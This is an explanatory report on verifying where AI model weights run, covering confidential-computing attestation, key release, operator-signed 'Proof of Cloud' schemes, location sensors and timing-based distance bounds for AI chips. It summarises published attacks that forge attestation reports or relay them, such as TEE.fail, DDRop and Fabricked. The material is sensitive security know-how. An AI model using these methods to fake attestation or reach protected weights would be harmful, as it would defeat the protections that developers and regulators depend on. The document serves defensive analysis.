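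### What the verifier checks

Anybody who receives the report can check it, and Intel leaves each verifier to decide what to check. The developer in California would normally

- follow the certificates up to Intel's root, to establish that a genuine Intel processor produced the report;
- compare the version numbers with Intel's current ones;
- compare the measurements with the hashes of the software it expects;
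- confirm that the report contains the nonce it sent.

The version numbers matter because a genuine processor running faulty security software still produces a valid signature. Google's engineers spent five months in 2025 examining two TDX features with Intel and found five vulnerabilities, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel fixed all five. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed more flaws in the TDX module, rated them high severity, and released updates. After operators install such updates, verifiers can use attestation to see which machines have them, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

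The verifier's information can also be out of date. Intel's lists of current versions and revoked certificates expire 30 days after the verifier downloads them. If Intel revoked a machine's certificate after learning that somebody had stolen the machine's key, a verifier using a saved list could keep accepting that machine for up to 30 days.

To check a measurement, which is a hash, a verifier must know which software produces it. The developer can compute the hash of its own software in advance. But some clouds add their own layer, called a paravisor, beneath the customer's operating system. To check that layer, the verifier needs the paravisor's source code to build the same program and compare hashes. Rezabek and colleagues note that outsiders could not do this for the paravisor that Microsoft Azure used before OpenHCL, its open-source successor.

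If the measurements match the expected values, that shows only what the machine loaded. If the expected software has a bug that lets an intruder copy the weights, the measurements will be the same before and after the theft.

### The fields of the report

The main fields of a TDX report are:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| TEE TCB SVN | Version numbers of the security software and firmware |
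| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module |
| SEAMATTRIBUTES | Settings of the TDX module |
| TDATTRIBUTES | Settings of the virtual machine, including whether debugging is on |
| MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents |
| MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Values for the virtual machine's owner and the owner's configuration |
| RTMR[0] | Chained hash of the firmware's data and configuration |
| RTMR[1] | Chained hash of the operating system's core and start-up settings |
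| RTMR[2] | Chained hash of applications |
| RTMR[3] | Reserved |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, such as a nonce |

No field in the attestation report identifies the country, the building or the data centre's operator. The owner fields refer to the owner of the virtual machine, not the owner of the hardware it runs on.

The virtual machine could write "Frankfurt" in REPORTDATA and the processor would sign it, but the signed value would be no better evidence of location than the region name in an Azure log, because the processor cannot detect its own location.

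The signed report comes with an identifier unique to the processor, much like a serial number. A verifier can use it to recognise a machine it has dealt with before, but not to tell whether the machine has moved since. Intel requires the operator to register a machine when it first starts and again after certain changes, such as adding or replacing a processor, but not after moving it to another country. The same server running the same software would produce an equally valid report in Frankfurt, in Virginia or outside a data centre.

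Attestation therefore deals well with the second of the five questions about location, what software the machine is running. It partly answers the first, which machine it is, by identifying the processor. It can also help a little with the question of copies. If the developer has studied the measured software and found no way for it to send the weights elsewhere, the developer has some assurance that this virtual machine isn't copying them. This doesn't rule out copies on other machines.

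### The GPU's own report

Intel's report covers the processor and the virtual machine, but most of the model's calculations happen on the GPU. Nvidia's recent data centre GPUs have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU stops the host's software from reading the GPU's memory and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine.

Each of these GPUs has a signing key and a certificate from Nvidia. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine or an outside service checks the report's signature and compares its measurements with Nvidia's reference values. A model that runs on eight GPUs, like the trillion-parameter Ling-2.6-1T, needs a valid report from each one. Nvidia's reports don't show the GPU's location either.

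The developer in California communicates with the GPU only through the virtual machine, and relies on the virtual machine's software to request a report from the GPU that will do the work. Intel's report is the developer's evidence that the virtual machine is running the right software. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes researchers who describe the confidential virtual machine as the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system. If an attacker can forge Intel's report, a genuine GPU report shows little, because the software may have got it from a GPU in another computer.

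### Releasing the key

Key release puts these reports to use: the developer's server in California hands over the key to the encrypted weights in Frankfurt only if the reports pass its checks. When the virtual machine starts, a typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It asks the developer's server for the decryption key, and the server replies with a nonce.
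3. It puts a hash of the nonce and its public key into REPORTDATA, and sends the server the signed report together with the reports from the GPUs.
4. The server checks the reports. If they pass, it encrypts the decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends the result.
5. The virtual machine recovers the decryption key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs.

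The operator's network carries every message in this exchange, but the operator can't read the decryption key without the private key. The signed report includes the public key, so the check would fail if the operator substituted its own. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (Vara Larsen, 2026) describes how engineers use the same approach to unlock a virtual machine's whole disk.

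If the cloud operator runs the server that checks the reports, the developer has to trust the operator to refuse bad requests. A developer who runs the server avoids this and also gets a log, which the operator cannot edit, of which processors requested the key and when.

If the server refuses a key by mistake, it can easily release the key later. But if it sends the key to the wrong machine, whoever controls that machine can decrypt the weights and keep a readable copy. The developer can refuse later requests and encrypt its next model with a different key, but it can't recover the copy.

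### What the makers leave out

Intel and AMD designed these systems mainly for cases where the cloud operator's software is hostile. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes the goal of TDX as protecting sensitive work even from compromised hypervisors and malicious insiders. An administrator in Frankfurt with full remote control of the server should still see only encrypted memory.

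Memory encryption also protects against some physical attacks. A thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere should get only encrypted data. But as Rezabek and colleagues explain, both companies leave the operator to guard the hardware and don't claim to protect against active tampering, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory while the machine is running.

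The phrase "malicious insiders" is therefore broader than the protection. The makers' promise covers an insider who has an administrator's password but not one who can open the server and attach equipment to it, and in a data centre the same company employs both.

The exclusion was easier to defend when such tampering seemed to need an expensive laboratory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites an earlier estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000.

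### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They built the equipment for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. The attack requires both physical access to the server and control of its software.

With this access, the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They could then sign a report for any software, whether or not it was running with any protection, and the report would verify against Intel's certificates. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The post puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

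Comparing version numbers would not have helped the verifier, because the machines had every update. A fresh nonce would not have helped either, because anyone with the stolen key can sign a new report for each nonce.

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this while running two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, with no TEE protection. A user who checked both the processor's report and the GPU's would have found nothing wrong, although the operator could read every prompt.

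They also tested BuilderNet, a system that handles transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum inside TDX machines. They found that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. According to the same forum post, this demonstration used a non-production copy of the system.

On AMD's machines, the researchers obtained a signing key from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. The risk therefore extends beyond attestation, because an attacker with the same access could try to take other secrets directly from protected memory.

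Two related attacks on older servers appeared shortly before TEE.fail. In WireTap, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers used physical access to extract an attestation key from SGX, the older Intel technology whose protected programs sign TDX reports. TEE.fail extends that attack to newer machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM, by a separate team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, lets an insider with limited physical access defeat attestation and insert a backdoor into protected software. The equipment in the two projects cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

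### What Intel and AMD replied

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed that the TEE.fail attack worked. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations because such attacks were out of scope.

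In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different physical attack on SEV-SNP, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model. AMD could address that flaw with new firmware, but the weakness behind TEE.fail is part of the processor's circuits.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies a shared cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM. As long as the encryption key stays the same, current server processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way every time, which leaves patterns an attacker can exploit. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. According to Chuang and colleagues, moving to the simpler encryption let Intel raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They also report that Intel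 told them it cannot fix existing processors with an update.

This trade-off is awkward for AI because large models need a lot of memory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google made the physical attacks cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* describes their device, which they built from $159 of parts. An attacker who controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else remotely. On Intel machines, the team got a virtual machine under its control to pass attestation as if it were running a customer's trusted software. Intel offers a stricter memory protection mode that blocks some of the team's other attacks, but not this one.

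They list technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the hardware during delivery, and governments that compel an operator to provide access among those who might get it. Jurisdiction therefore still matters. A confidential virtual machine may keep an American provider's administrators away from a French customer's data, but it gives much weaker protection if a government can order the provider to open the server.

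Some attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access. One of them, Fabricked, gives a malicious cloud host full access to supposedly protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. It worked 100% of the time in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a second software-only attack that can also read and change protected memory and forge reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes a third, Skyfall, which exposes data.

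SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a hostile host, so these attacks, unlike TEE.fail, defeat a protection AMD promises. Locks and guards don't stop them if the operator is the attacker.

Researchers also reported a software-only attack in which a malicious host could infer sensitive data from TDX machines by observing how they use shared parts of the processor. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), states that customers can prevent this by following Intel's security guidance when they write the software that runs inside the virtual machine. A verifier who relies on that answer has to examine the customer's program as well as Intel's.

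Intel is also changing part of its chain of keys. In October it announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX and that it will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The programs that sign TDX reports currently run inside SGX, so later processors will presumably need another way to sign them. This change could remove one target for attackers, but it does not by itself change how the processor encrypts memory.

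### The report depends on the building

These results make attestation circular as evidence about location. A verifier can rely on the report only if nobody has tampered with the machine, which in practice requires the machine to be in a well-guarded place, but the report does not show what kind of place it is in. As a result, Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

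Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the machine requesting its key belongs to an attacker who has stolen an attestation key. A guarded machine in Frankfurt and the attacker's machine will both almost always produce a valid report, so the chance is still about 1% after the developer checks the report. The check would expose an attacker without a stolen key, but it can't distinguish a guarded machine from one that somebody has successfully tampered with.

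If the developer accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, the attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home, even if the Frankfurt data centre is perfectly guarded. The attacker could then use that key to forge a report that the server is running the developer's exact software, and the developer's key server would have no basis for rejecting it. The scheme's security therefore depends on the physical protection of every machine the verifier would accept, including those outside the data centre.

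The risk is greatest in systems that let strangers join. Many cryptocurrency networks are designed to avoid trusting operators, so they accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. But Intel's design relies on the operator for physical security, so these networks lack the trusted party that the hardware makers assumed would guard the machine.

A developer who already has good reason to trust the Frankfurt operator's guards is in a much better position. If the hardware works as Intel intends, attestation narrows the group who could read the weights from everyone with administrator access to the few people who can open the server. It also protects against an intruder who breaks into the operator's systems from abroad. TEE.fail does not remove these considerable benefits if the machine is actually well guarded.

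The developer can make an attack harder by accepting reports only from a list of particular processors, identified by the identifier that accompanies each report. A key stolen from a server in a garage would then be useless unless that server's processor was on the list. But somebody has to compile the list and know where each processor is. Since TEE.fail, some operators of TEE systems have begun using such lists or checking which cloud company runs a machine.

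### Reports relayed from another machine

An attacker may be able to deceive a verifier without forging a report. The verifier communicates with the machine over a network, so whoever answers at the expected address can forward the verifier's request to a different machine and send back its reply. That reply has the right nonce, a valid signature and the expected measurements, because a real confidential virtual machine produced it in response to the verifier's request. It does not show whether other computers relayed it.

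The nonce proves that the report is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection, as in the key release example, where the report contains the virtual machine's public key. A machine relaying the report can then pass on the encrypted messages but should be unable to read them.

Tying an attestation report to a connection is hard to do securely. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard method for encrypting internet connections. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The problem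 affected products including the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

Combining a processor and a GPU from different makers creates another weakness. Their reports may both be genuine but come from different computers, as TEE.fail showed in tests with Nvidia GPUs. Two valid signatures do not prove that the chips are working together, so the verifier needs separate evidence of that.

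Even a well-designed connection proves only which virtual machine can read the data, not where that machine is. The operator could forward the traffic from Frankfurt to a data centre in another country, to a genuine TDX machine running the expected software. The attestation report would be accurate, the encryption would work, and the developer in California would still see a Frankfurt network address.

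## Tying a machine to a named data centre operator

An attestation report doesn't identify who guards the machine, so several proposals add a second signature, from the data centre's operator. The goal is Proof of Cloud, which is cryptographic evidence that an attested machine belongs to a named data centre operator.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* argues that this requires no new trust from customers, who already depend on the operator to guard the hardware and may as well know who it is. Flashbots has a direct interest in the question because it runs BuilderNet (the Ethereum system in the TEE.fail tests) and other services whose users are often anonymous competitors. A trader who sends secret code to a stranger's machine has only the attestation report to rely on, whereas a bank that rents from Google can sue if Google breaks their contract.

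The operator's signature can make a large difference. In the earlier example, checking the report still left the AI developer in California with a 1% chance that the machine requesting its key belonged to an attacker with a stolen attestation key. Suppose the developer also demands a well-run operator's signature, and only one such attacker in twenty can get a key from a machine that has one. The chance then falls to

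(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.05%.

The "one in twenty" is invented, and the real figure depends on how well the operator keeps track of its machines, including when they leave the data centre. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt has vouched for a server, and eighteen months later a technician takes it home without telling anyone.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Its two roots of trust are Intel and the data centre operator. Intel uses its keys to vouch for the processor and the TDX report. The operator vouches for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the machine loaded at start-up and signs that record. Each TPM has its own key, and DCEA assumes that the operator certifies this key only when the TPM is in the operator's data centre.

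Like TDX, a TPM records start-up as chained hashes in registers. Clouds can also give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. A confidential virtual machine that has one therefore leaves two records of the same start-up:

| What the machine loaded | TPM registers | TDX register |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware data and configuration | 1, 7 | RTMR[0] |
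| Core of the operating system, start-up settings | 2–5 | RTMR[1] |
| Applications | 8–15 | RTMR[2] |

The verifier sends a nonce, gets both signed records and checks that they agree. The values may not match directly, because one TDX register can cover what the TPM spreads over several. A program inside the virtual machine can solve this by calculating the expected values from the TPM's log of start-up events.

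This comparison is meant to catch a host that runs the virtual machine on its own hardware while fetching TPM records from a genuine cloud server elsewhere. The registers will differ if the two machines loaded different software. But Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that machines that load identical software have identical values, so a match doesn't prove that both records came from one machine. DCEA therefore also has the virtual machine put a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX report, and the verifier rejects a TPM record signed with any other key.

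The strength of this link depends on who runs the software beneath the virtual machine. In the managed setting, which most cloud customers use, the operator runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM and certifies the virtual TPM's key, so the link depends on the operator's integrity rather than on hardware.

In the bare-metal setting, a tenant rents a whole server and installs their own hypervisor. The operator still guards the building, but the verifier may have no reason to trust the tenant. DCEA therefore combines the server's physical TPM with an Intel feature that measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM's software as they start. The virtual TPM can use its signing key only if those measurements match the approved ones, so a tenant who modifies the hypervisor loses the use of the key.

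Of the five clouds Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google Cloud offered what DCEA needs in both settings. AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the TDX registers that record what loads after launch, so DCEA doesn't yet work with it.

The check takes little time, and the delay is trivial for a developer who checks a machine once before releasing a key. Over 500 runs, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a signed record and a physical one about 0.55 seconds. A TDX report took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud, and comparing the records took about 0.2 seconds. The team adds up these separately timed parts to get roughly 0.6 seconds for the whole check. On the team's own bare-metal machine, the TDX report alone took 1.1 seconds. The team inferred from their public internet address that the machines used for the TPM timings were in Canada, which is much weaker evidence than the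 kind it proposes.

### What the proof assumes

Rezabek and colleagues also offer a formal proof. They define an imaginary TEE that can truthfully attest that it is in the cloud, and argue that no observer could tell DCEA apart from it. This holds even if an attacker controls all of the host's software and can read, delay or alter every message. The proof builds on a framework called AGATE, and one step relies on a statement that AGATE gives only as a conjecture.

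The proof concerns attacks by software, and the team takes the following for granted:

- Intel's keys and chips are sound, the TPM is genuine, and neither has a flaw that is still unknown.
- Nobody tampers with the hardware, either in the data centre or on its way there.
- The operator issues valid certificates for its TPMs.
- If the hardware leaves the protected location, somebody clears its sensitive keys.

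The last two assumptions cover most of what a customer wants to know about location. DCEA securely delivers the operator's claim about a TPM to the verifier, but the operator is still the only party that knows where the TPM is.

The technician's theft violates the last assumption. The TPM leaves with the server, its certificate still traces back to the operator, and an unmodified hypervisor still produces the approved measurements. If nobody has cleared the keys, a bare-metal server would pass every DCEA check in the technician's garage, as it did in Frankfurt. In the managed setting, the result would depend on how the operator stores the virtual TPM's keys, and the customer cannot see this.

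### Platform Ownership Endorsements

Intel's own proposal, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is simpler. It is a signed token stating that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The cloud provider or another fleet manager signs it, not Intel. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out the format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

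POE uses two identifiers. Each processor has a permanent one, which nobody can change. The machine as a whole has a resettable one, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which it generates when it first starts. Flashbots describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The provider collects the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys and enters them in an inventory.
2. Staff install the server, and it generates its PIID.
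3. A manifest signed by Intel shows which processors the machine with that PIID contains.
4. The provider confirms that those processors are in its inventory, and signs a token binding the PIID to the owner's name.
5. When a customer's virtual machine produces an attestation report, the evidence includes the PIID.
6. The verifier checks the token's signature and dates, and compares its PIID with the one in the evidence. If they are identical, the verifier learns the owner's name.

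If maintenance gives a server a new PIID, the provider can use the permanent identifiers to verify that the hardware is the same before issuing a new token.

The token doesn't include a location. The only claim about the machine that Bronk and colleagues allow is its owner's name, preferably as an internet domain such as "csp.example". The signer and the owner may be different companies, so a careful verifier checks both names. The verifier also has to decide which signers to trust, because the draft doesn't specify them.

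A token is valid between two dates. The draft sets no maximum validity period, and Intel's token-generating software defaults to five years, although Bronk and colleagues advise keeping the period short. The format has no way to cancel a single token early. A provider can revoke the certificate it signed with, but that cancels every token that depends on the certificate, so the draft suggests separate certificates for separate fleets or batches. When a machine changes owner, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives it a new PIID and makes the old tokens useless.

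A reset works well when the operator sells old servers and follows the procedure, but a technician who steals a server has every reason to skip it. Flashbots confirms that a stolen machine restarted without a reset keeps its PIID and can go on producing valid evidence of being in the cloud. If the machine received a five-year token at installation and was stolen 18 months later, it would pass for another three and a half years.

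Shorter token lifetimes narrow this window. If thefts are equally likely at any point in a token's life, a stolen server's token remains valid for an average of two and a half years if it lasts five years, but 15 days if it lasts 30 days. Shorter lifetimes help only if the provider notices that the server is gone and stops renewing its token. If a program automatically renews tokens for every server in the inventory, and nobody removes the stolen server from it, that server will get a new token every month.

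The theft is worse than a false address because the technician can now try, without time pressure, to extract the server's attestation key with an attack like TEE.fail. Putting the server back in its rack wouldn't undo the damage.

POE also covers less than DCEA, because it doesn't check the hypervisor. This is partly deliberate, since the PIID stays the same when the operator updates the machine's security software and the provider doesn't have to issue new tokens after each update. But a dishonest administrator could run a modified hypervisor on properly endorsed hardware and try to infer secrets from how the virtual machine behaves. DCEA's bare-metal setting is designed to detect such a change. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both, with POE to identify the fleet and DCEA to check the software.

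POE is easier to deploy, but it was still at an early stage in 2026. Intel has released a first version of its POE generator, which can extract the identifiers from a machine's records, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum.

### Google's public registry

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how Google Cloud customers can already check whether a TDX machine is Google's. The verifier takes the processor identifier that comes with a TDX report and looks it up in a public registry. If the machine is listed, the verifier gets a record of its location and the date when Google last issued the machine's attestation certificates.

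In Google's example, the location is "us-central1". Google labels this a "zone", its word for an area within a region, but "us-central1" is the name of a region.

A second check identifies the virtual machine. Google hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number, and places the result in the MROWNER field of the TDX report. The verifier computes the same hash and compares the two, which prevents anyone from passing off one customer's report as another's. Because the hash includes the zone, a signed TDX report on Google Cloud contains a location in hashed form, but Google supplies this value and the processor can't check it.

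Flashbots has added Google's registry check to its verification software. Flashbots would prefer POE, which any provider could adopt, but Google's check is available now and takes a single web request. Microsoft has its own service for validating attestation reports from Azure. A verifier that deals with several clouds has to learn each provider's system.

If the technician steals the server, a registry has one clear advantage over a five-year token, because Google could delete the record as soon as it discovered the loss, and every later lookup would fail. Until then, the record would still show the old region. An old date on the record might make a verifier suspicious, but it would be weak evidence that the server had moved, since it is only the date of some paperwork and a server can stay in its rack for a long time without needing new certificates.

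Registries can also reveal an operator's mistakes. If a provider copies a virtual machine's saved state along with its virtual TPM's signing key, two machines end up with the same identity. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public log of these keys so that anyone can spot a duplicate.

Publishing this information may reveal where a customer's systems run. The team suggests two ways to avoid this. The virtual machine could compare the records itself and release only a yes or no. Or it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that its machine is on a list of approved providers' hardware without revealing which provider it is. The team expects the main difficulty to be persuading cloud companies to publish the lists.

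### From owner to place

DCEA and POE establish who vouched for a machine at some point in the past. To conclude that the machine is in Frankfurt today, the verifier must also establish several things the signature doesn't cover: that the operator's records were right, that the machine hasn't moved since, that the operator keeps such machines in its own guarded buildings, and that the relevant building is in Frankfurt.

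The last step can fail even if nobody steals the machine. If the operator moves the server from Frankfurt to its own data centre in Virginia, the owner hasn't changed, so there is no reason to reset the machine and the POE token remains valid and accurate. This may be fine for a customer worried about physical attacks, because the same company still controls physical access to the server. But the token doesn't help a customer with a data residency rule, because it doesn't show which country the server is in. It would expose an operator that secretly forwarded the customer's traffic to another company's machines, but not one that forwarded it to its own machines abroad.

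The owner may not control the building either. In *Mind the Gap*, a short paper with the same title as Flashbots' article, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that different companies may make the hardware, run the facility that assembles it, maintain the software and sell the service. They describe Proof of Cloud as a "point-in-time snapshot" that depends on the provider's inventory and maintenance. They also describe a version of the removed-server case in which the operator is compromised or complicit and the machine keeps producing valid evidence from an uncontrolled location.

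### When reputation deters an operator

If the proof depends on the operator's word, something has to keep the operator honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that everybody trusts, arguing that tampering with a customer's machine would lose the provider far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company and an ordinary customer, because thousands of businesses would reconsider their contracts if Google were found to have opened a server to read one customer's data. But reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. If an operator would lose $20 billion from a discovered attack, and the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss is $200 million. That would deter an operator from stealing a hospital's records, but perhaps not from stealing model weights that cost a billion dollars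 to develop. These figures are invented, but a theft could go undiscovered, because physical attacks have become harder to notice and copying a file leaves the original in place.

The operator can't always be assumed to have no interest in the weights it hosts. Google, for example, rents out servers and also develops its own AI models, so another developer's weights could be worth more to it than to a company that only runs data centres, though stealing them would be a drastic step.

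The argument from reputation is weaker still for people inside the company. A technician who steals a server and sells it bears almost none of the damage to the company's reputation and might receive all of the buyer's money. A government that orders an operator to open a machine doesn't depend on the operator's reputation, and customers may blame the operator less for obeying an order than for stealing. A small operator has less reputation to lose, and one going bankrupt has hardly any. Its creditors may sell the servers quickly, and if nobody resets them, their tokens could last longer than the company that signed them.

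Reputation also does little to protect against honest mistakes. An operator can lose track of a server, as TikTok lost track of European users' data, and would keep vouching for the server in good faith.

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for running AI requests from its devices on its own servers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach cite its hardware checks as an example of vertical integration, in which one company controls how the hardware is made, set up and kept intact while running. This involves fewer companies, so a machine has fewer chances to go missing between them. But they note that this approach doesn't let independent outsiders verify the hardware. If a server disappeared from one of Apple's data centres, customers would depend on Apple to notice and cut it off.

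Rezabek and colleagues think a similar approach could work for machines outside the big clouds. A trusted certifier would vouch for a company's own server room, using attestation, cases that show signs of tampering, and records from intrusion detectors. The technician might still be able to carry the server away, but such a case would make it harder to open the server secretly and return it.

### Location labels, sensors and visits

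A more direct approach is to include the location in the signed evidence. In the simplest version, an administrator enters a label such as "Germany", and the TPM signs it together with the start-up record. The signature prevents later changes to the label but doesn't prove that the server is there. If the technician takes the server to Poland, the TPM will still sign "Germany".

Krishnan, Smith and colleagues objected in the Internet-Draft *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI* (October 2025) that customers have to trust a cloud's region labels with no cryptographic proof of where the machines are. They proposed attaching a satellite receiver or mobile modem to a few servers in each data centre, and using short timing checks to show that the other servers are nearby.

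*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the draft, combines the position, the start-up record and a fresh nonce in one statement signed by the TPM, so that nobody can attach an old position to a new record. A developer could then release the key to its model weights only to a machine whose position and start-up record both pass verification. The draft contrasts this with POE, which establishes who controls the hardware rather than where it is. It leaves open how to determine the legal jurisdiction from a position, and it will expire on 15 December 2026 unless somebody renews it.

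A working sensor does better than the other methods when someone moves the server, because it measures the position again each time. In the technician's garage, a receiver that hasn't been tampered with would report the garage. But the technician also has the receiver, and can try to feed it false signals. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM will sign whatever the sensor reports, "including spoofed data". They recommend satellite signals with cryptographic authentication, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, and confirmation from a mobile network operator. Their highest level of trust requires both, plus checks for anomalies such as sudden jumps in position. The mobile operator is another company to trust, and they warn that a coerced or compromised operator could give a false location.

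Satellite signals may not reach a machine in a data centre, for example when the server is inside a metal cage (Richardson, 2026). Richardson's September draft, *Geographic Attestation Results*, mainly defines a common format for conclusions about location, with fields from the country down to the room, cabinet and rack position. It also includes a procedure in which a human auditor visits the data centre with a smartphone or a special device and signs a statement of where the machine is.

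Unlike the operator's signature, the auditor's comes from a person who went to the machine and need not work for the operator. Richardson expects a satellite reading from a phone to be good for seconds and an auditor's statement for months. If the auditor visits Frankfurt in March and signs a statement valid for six months, and the technician takes the server in April, a verifier who checks in August will still find a valid signature for a rack in Frankfurt.

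## Timing signals to bound the distance of an AI chip

Ping-based location verification tests where a machine is at the moment of the check, whereas an auditor's statement describes the day of the visit and an operator's signature is only as current as the operator's records. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, times the signed reply, and calculates the greatest distance the chip could be from it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close.

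Much of the later work builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. They had export controls in mind. A company can lawfully buy advanced chips in Malaysia and then smuggle them into China, and the US government has no reliable way to notice. The same test could help the AI developer in California check whether the machine requesting its weights is really near Frankfurt.

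### The distance bound

One round of the test goes as follows:

1. The landmark server creates a nonce, sends it to the machine and starts its clock.
2. The machine's software passes the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that should never leave it.
4. The machine sends the signed reply back.
5. The landmark server stops its clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

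If the owner could predict the nonce, the machine could send its reply before the request arrived and seem closer than it is. The signature stops another computer near the landmark from answering in the chip's place. Only the landmark's clock matters, so the owner gains nothing by setting the machine's clock wrong.

If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

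d ≤ v·t/2

This holds even if the message takes one route out and another back, because the signal has to cover at least 2d in total. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the figure to about 100 km.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 8 milliseconds. Then

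d ≤ 300 km/ms × 8 ms / 2 = 1,200 km.

The chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. All of mainland China is outside the circle too. But Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are inside it, so the verifier still doesn't know which country the chip is in.

If the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, the same reply would put the chip within 800 km and also rule out Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. That conclusion is safe only if the signal went through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a verifier worried about a well-funded cheat should use the larger circle.

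Any time the chip spends preparing its reply increases the distance bound. A TDX report, which took about 50 milliseconds on Google Cloud, would add 7,500 km and make the bound almost useless. A system therefore has to separate the slow proof of identity from the fast reply. A plan for implementing the IAPS proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics. Under this plan, the chip first uses its certificate to set up an encrypted connection with each landmark, which then times short messages over that connection. Encrypting a short reply takes only about 10 microseconds, which adds 1.5 km, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a related design that uses mobile networks.

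### What a slow reply means

If a reply reaches Singapore 40 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away. It could be in Beijing or in the next building, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and a busy machine may answer late. The owner can also delay the reply on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes timing as one-sided evidence because the operator of a machine can lengthen the round trip but can't make it shorter than the distance requires.

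A verifier can therefore use the test to confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not to prove that it is somewhere else. One fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near, even if all the others are slow. In the implementation plan, each landmark typically takes 20 measurements and uses the shortest. If 19 replies take more than 30 milliseconds and one takes 8, the chip is within 1,200 km of the landmark.

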